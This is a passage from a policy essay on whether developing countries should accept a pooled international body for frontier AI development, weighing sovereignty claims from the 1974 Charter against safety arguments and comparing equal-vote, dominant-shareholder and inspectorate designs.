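The freedom that developing countries claimed in 1974 had limits. Besides calling for disarmament, the Charter makes every state responsible for ensuring that activities within its jurisdiction do not damage the environment of other states. The same reasoning extends beyond pollution to an AI system that escapes its operators' control, because the harm would cross borders and the victims would have had no say in the risk. Stauffacher argues that a country's development suffers little if it promises to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states should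 prefer joint control out of self-interest, because a race to superintelligence would do them so much harm.

That justifies a ban on dangerous systems, but a pooled body builds them itself and stops others from doing so. Its defenders also need to show that one joint project would be safer than several separate ones, and that nothing less restrictive would work.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) supports the first claim. Companies now compete to develop frontier AI, which leaves them less room for caution. A single project could balance development with safety research as its members thought appropriate, and it could also be more democratic. But a successful project might become powerful compared with any one signatory state, and a small country would have particular reason to worry about that.

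*A CERN for AI is a distraction* disputes the second claim and favours an inspectorate. It predicts that a new joint laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless other developers paused. If so, a laboratory that competed with them would add little to safety. Any safety benefit would have to come from stopping the other developers, and developing countries would object to that.

The UN committee that supervises the right to science says a limit on research should be the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. The committee wrote this test for restrictions on individuals, but it is useful here too. A pooled body would pass only if inspection and licensing could not make separate projects safe enough. There is no direct evidence on whether they could, because neither kind of institution exists for frontier AI. Rival companies may neglect safety under any inspector, and one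 large project may become careless because nobody outside it can build a comparable system to check its work.

States may also disagree about the danger for a long time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. AI powers may not agree to much until they see themselves in a similar position. Until then, an outside government can reasonably suspect that they talk about shared safety to hide an interest in staying ahead, though this suspicion would not reduce the danger.

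### The case for refusing

A government making this objection would do best to rely less on legal rights and more on experience. It can still use the Charter to describe what is wrong with the offer. Under article 17, states should help developing countries "free of any conditions derogating from their sovereignty". A share of AI profits that depends on a country's promise not to train large models comes with such a condition.

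A country also has practical reasons, beyond pride, to develop indigenous technology. If its engineers spend ten years adapting models that others built, it may be unable to resume frontier work after leaving the pooled body, even if it is legally free to do so. Stauffacher adds a security reason. In June 2026 attackers struck data centres in the Gulf because the computing power supported one side's military operations, and the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in countries that had no part in the conflict. However, this is a better argument for spreading data centres across countries than for training rival models.

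Many writers on AI governance also distrust those already ahead. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that states and companies with superior resources use them to extend their lead and to dominate the institutions that set the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly warns that using hardware to verify how countries use AI could leave developing countries with machines they can use but not govern. A pooled body would concentrate these powers further.

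The strongest part of the historical case against pooling is that earlier promises delivered little or nothing to the countries counting on them. This was true of seabed miners' duty to sell their technology, the TRIPS incentives and Iran's stake in a French-led enrichment company. Stauffacher says that much of the developing world sees article IV's promise to share nuclear technology as "under-delivered". Newer plans do not always take account of this record. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends sharing technology through controlled flows of computing power and algorithms, and cites the TRIPS transfer provisions as a model.

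A pooled body would make the problem worse because a country stops building its own systems on the day it joins, while most of the benefits arrive years later. By then its engineers may have left, and the other members may have a system far beyond anything it could produce. If those members decided to share less of the benefits, the country would have little leverage over them.

### The case for joining

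Defenders of pooling can cite the same Charter. Article 33 requires each provision to be interpreted in the context of the others, so a government that quotes the article on sovereignty must also accept the articles on joint decisions, shared benefits and the seabed. Developing countries saw no contradiction between these articles. They voted in 1969 to halt seabed mining until an international regime existed, and the G77 at first wanted the new authority to control all such mining. The programme's closest modern successors still want common institutions. Progressive International's *Program of Action on the Construction of a New International Economic Order* draws on a declaration that calls for new bodies "to share critical technology".

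Objectors have good answers to this. The seabed belonged to nobody, no company had a lead in mining it, and the G77 expected an equal vote. Progressive International wants an institution that developing countries run themselves. These examples show that developing countries would pool an industry on terms they liked, not that they would accept a body with a dominant American shareholder.

Defenders of pooling can concede all of that, because it makes the dispute one about terms. A government that would accept a pooled body with equal votes and a fair share is not claiming that states have an inalienable freedom to build frontier AI. The complaint about broken promises is also about terms, since a kept promise would answer it.

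Supporters of pooling can also point out that the ozone fund, which paid for identifiable work, did better than the vague incentives in TRIPS, which is evidence for writing firmer commitments. But the seabed miners' duty to sell technology was firmly worded and still did not last, because the countries with the technology would not join on those terms. The objectors have the stronger case here, since a commitment that powerful members dislike is unlikely to last unless they have already paid or would lose something by breaking it.

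Defenders have a stronger reply, which is that most countries that refused to pool would still depend on American or Chinese companies in which they have no vote, and would be subject to export controls that can change in a week. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that private and national projects also lose legitimacy as AI advances, because one company or one country would make decisions for all of humanity. Abecassis and colleagues consider a partnership of mid-sized powers "essential for safeguarding the sovereignty" of its members. Their partnership leaves outsiders free to build their own AI, so it supports sharing a laboratory more than giving one laboratory the exclusive right to build.

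A bad pooled body could still be worse than the present arrangement, however unequal that is. With several competing suppliers, Kenya can switch from an American model to a Chinese or French one. A single body would end that choice for frontier models and could then raise prices or demand political favours.

### Three further challenges

The argument may rest too much on history. The votes of 120 governments in 1974 do not make a demand just, and several of those governments were dictatorships that shared little with their own people. Nor does the 1969 vote on the seabed oblige anyone to support an AI monopoly today. But history is useful as evidence of which promises last, and it can support a claim directly when the complaint is about the past. Article 16 of the Charter makes states that practise colonialism responsible for compensating the countries they exploited. That would be an argument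 for payment, but it would not establish a freedom to train a particular kind of model.

Some governments prefer to argue from what they contribute now, which avoids the problem of ancestry. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected Africa's minerals to its demand for a role in setting the rules. Buyers already pay for cobalt, so the claim has to be that they pay too little or that suppliers deserve something beyond payment.

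A right held by a government may also do little for its people. Lean reports that the moratorium proposed by campaigners from developing countries in 2026 would also cover remote biometric recognition and spyware. Governments are among the buyers of such systems, and a ministry could invoke national sovereignty to defend a project that makes its own citizens less safe. The conditions that the UN General Assembly attached to development policy in the 1986 Declaration would weaken that defence.

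Others doubt that states are the right parties. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected at the UN that regulating AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". In his view, the freedom to build belongs to inventors and companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between North and South. If so, citizens would have less control over a privately owned national frontier programme than the word "national" implies.

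The best reply is that only states can negotiate a treaty like this. Citizens also lose bargaining power if their government gives up its freedom for nothing, and a pooled body would be made up of governments with the same faults. It therefore makes sense for the treaty to specify where the benefits go, for example to clinics and schools that publish their accounts. Some governments would call that a condition on their sovereignty and cite article 17, but their case would be weak when the money is owed to the people rather than the ministry.

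The hardest challenge concerns states that have no frontier programme. Stauffacher thinks that no low- or middle-income country can fund a frontier training run alone, and that adapting open models provides most of the development value at a fraction of the cost. Dunya News reports that the World Bank's optimistic forecast for AI and development depends on better electricity, connectivity and skills. A country that lacks these seems to give up very little by promising not to build a frontier model.

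A country that cannot build frontier AI today still gives up the option of building it later if it agrees to pooling. That option has value even if the country never uses it, because computing may get cheaper and several countries could pay for a regional project together. The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment plant when it gave up uranium enrichment, and it still got valuable terms in return.

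Such a country also has leverage through its territory. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) calls the need for worldwide coverage perhaps the strongest argument for involving developing countries, since bad actors can move or hide their location. A company that could not train a model in a member state might move to a non-member with cheap power. Members therefore need promises from countries that could host a laboratory as well as from those that could build one. A very poor country with little electricity has little leverage even here, and its objection rests mostly on fairness.

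### Three designs

The table applies the four claims to three possible institutions. The first combines the seabed authority's equal votes with firm payments, the second follows Forethought's plan, and the third resembles what the national leaders called for in September 2026. The ratings are judgements about typical versions of each.

| Claim | Equal votes and guaranteed benefits | One dominant shareholder | Inspectorate |
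|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to build | Ends at the frontier, equally for all members | Ends at the frontier, in practice for most outsiders too | Continues, under safety rules |
| Claim to receive | Met only if the treaty includes training and jobs in the project | Mostly unmet; outsiders can pay to use some finished models | Help with testing and little else |
| Claim to a share | Met if payments do not depend on a yearly vote | Partly met, by a small percentage that the founders can withdraw | Unmet |
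| Claim to a vote | Met, though any state can lose | Unmet for states that cannot buy in | Depends on who sets the standards |

Of the two bodies that would pool development, the equal-vote body answers the objection better. States would still give up the freedom to build, but every member would do so and each would help decide what happened next. Its weakness is that the leading AI countries would probably stay out, since the G77 could win even a two-thirds vote without them. The United States refused to join the seabed authority partly over voting, when much less was at stake. Giving each state one vote would also underrepresent people in populous countries. India and China together have about a third of the world's population but would have about 1 percent of the votes.

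A body with one dominant shareholder has the opposite problem. The United States might join, but the plan gives objectors almost all the grounds they need. An outsider's reserved share could still be worth more than it would ever get from aid, so a government that cared only about income might accept. A government that cared about domination would have good reason to refuse.

The objection barely applies to an inspectorate, because any state may build frontier AI if it meets the standards, and a state that builds none has little to inspect. But this freedom would mean little if inspectors demanded security that only the richest laboratories could afford, so the cost of compliance matters as much as the wording of the rules. Equal treatment matters too, as it did to India in the 1950s talks on nuclear inspections. Inspectors would have to start in the United States and China, since most of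 the relevant companies are there.

But an inspectorate provides the least of what developing countries have been asking for. It would protect a freedom that few of them can use and leave the distribution of AI much as it is. They would need a separate fund or technology programme, and past experience gives them little reason to expect one to follow automatically. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recognises the tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty, and concludes that private governance organisations could work across borders more easily than governments. That approach would require even less of states, but it would not give developing countries a share or a vote.

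### Terms that would answer the objection

Some terms would make a pooled body much harder to refuse. They follow from the history rather than from any one published plan.

The rule should apply to everyone at the same time, so the United States, China and their companies would have to stop frontier work outside the pool on the same day as other members. Stauffacher wants safety rules to depend on what a system can do, not on who built it, which would help keep the threshold neutral. Members other than the largest shareholder should also control reviews of the threshold.

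Benefits should begin before a country gives anything up. Stauffacher asks for access that is "real, funded, and early". Computing time, training posts and a first payment could arrive a year or two before the ban took effect in the receiving country. Engineers from that country should also work inside the project, since otherwise the country would receive finished products but lose the skills to make them.

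Countries should have a remedy that does not depend on the goodwill of the members who broke their word. The treaty could release a country from the ban if payments stopped. That would protect India much better than Kenya, because India might be able to resume building. Kenya would need money that a trustee already held, or a working copy of the model in its region.

Forethought's plan includes a safeguard that could help. The plan would encrypt the most advanced models, if that is technically possible, and give each of the nine founders part of the key. Two thirds of the holders would have to agree to unlock a model, so six founders could do it. If five developing countries also held parts, unlocking a model would take ten of the fourteen holders, and the founders could not do it alone. However, any five holders could then block a model that everyone else wanted.

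Enforcement against outsiders is the most difficult term to settle. The objection is much weaker if members only withhold their own chips and models, because a refusal to sell is hard to describe as a violation. Members could safely limit themselves to this with a country that cannot build frontier AI without their chips and models. But China can, so if it stayed outside the body, restraint would let the race continue and coercion would risk a conflict. A pooled body would need to offer China terms it could accept, and the United States might well refuse those terms.
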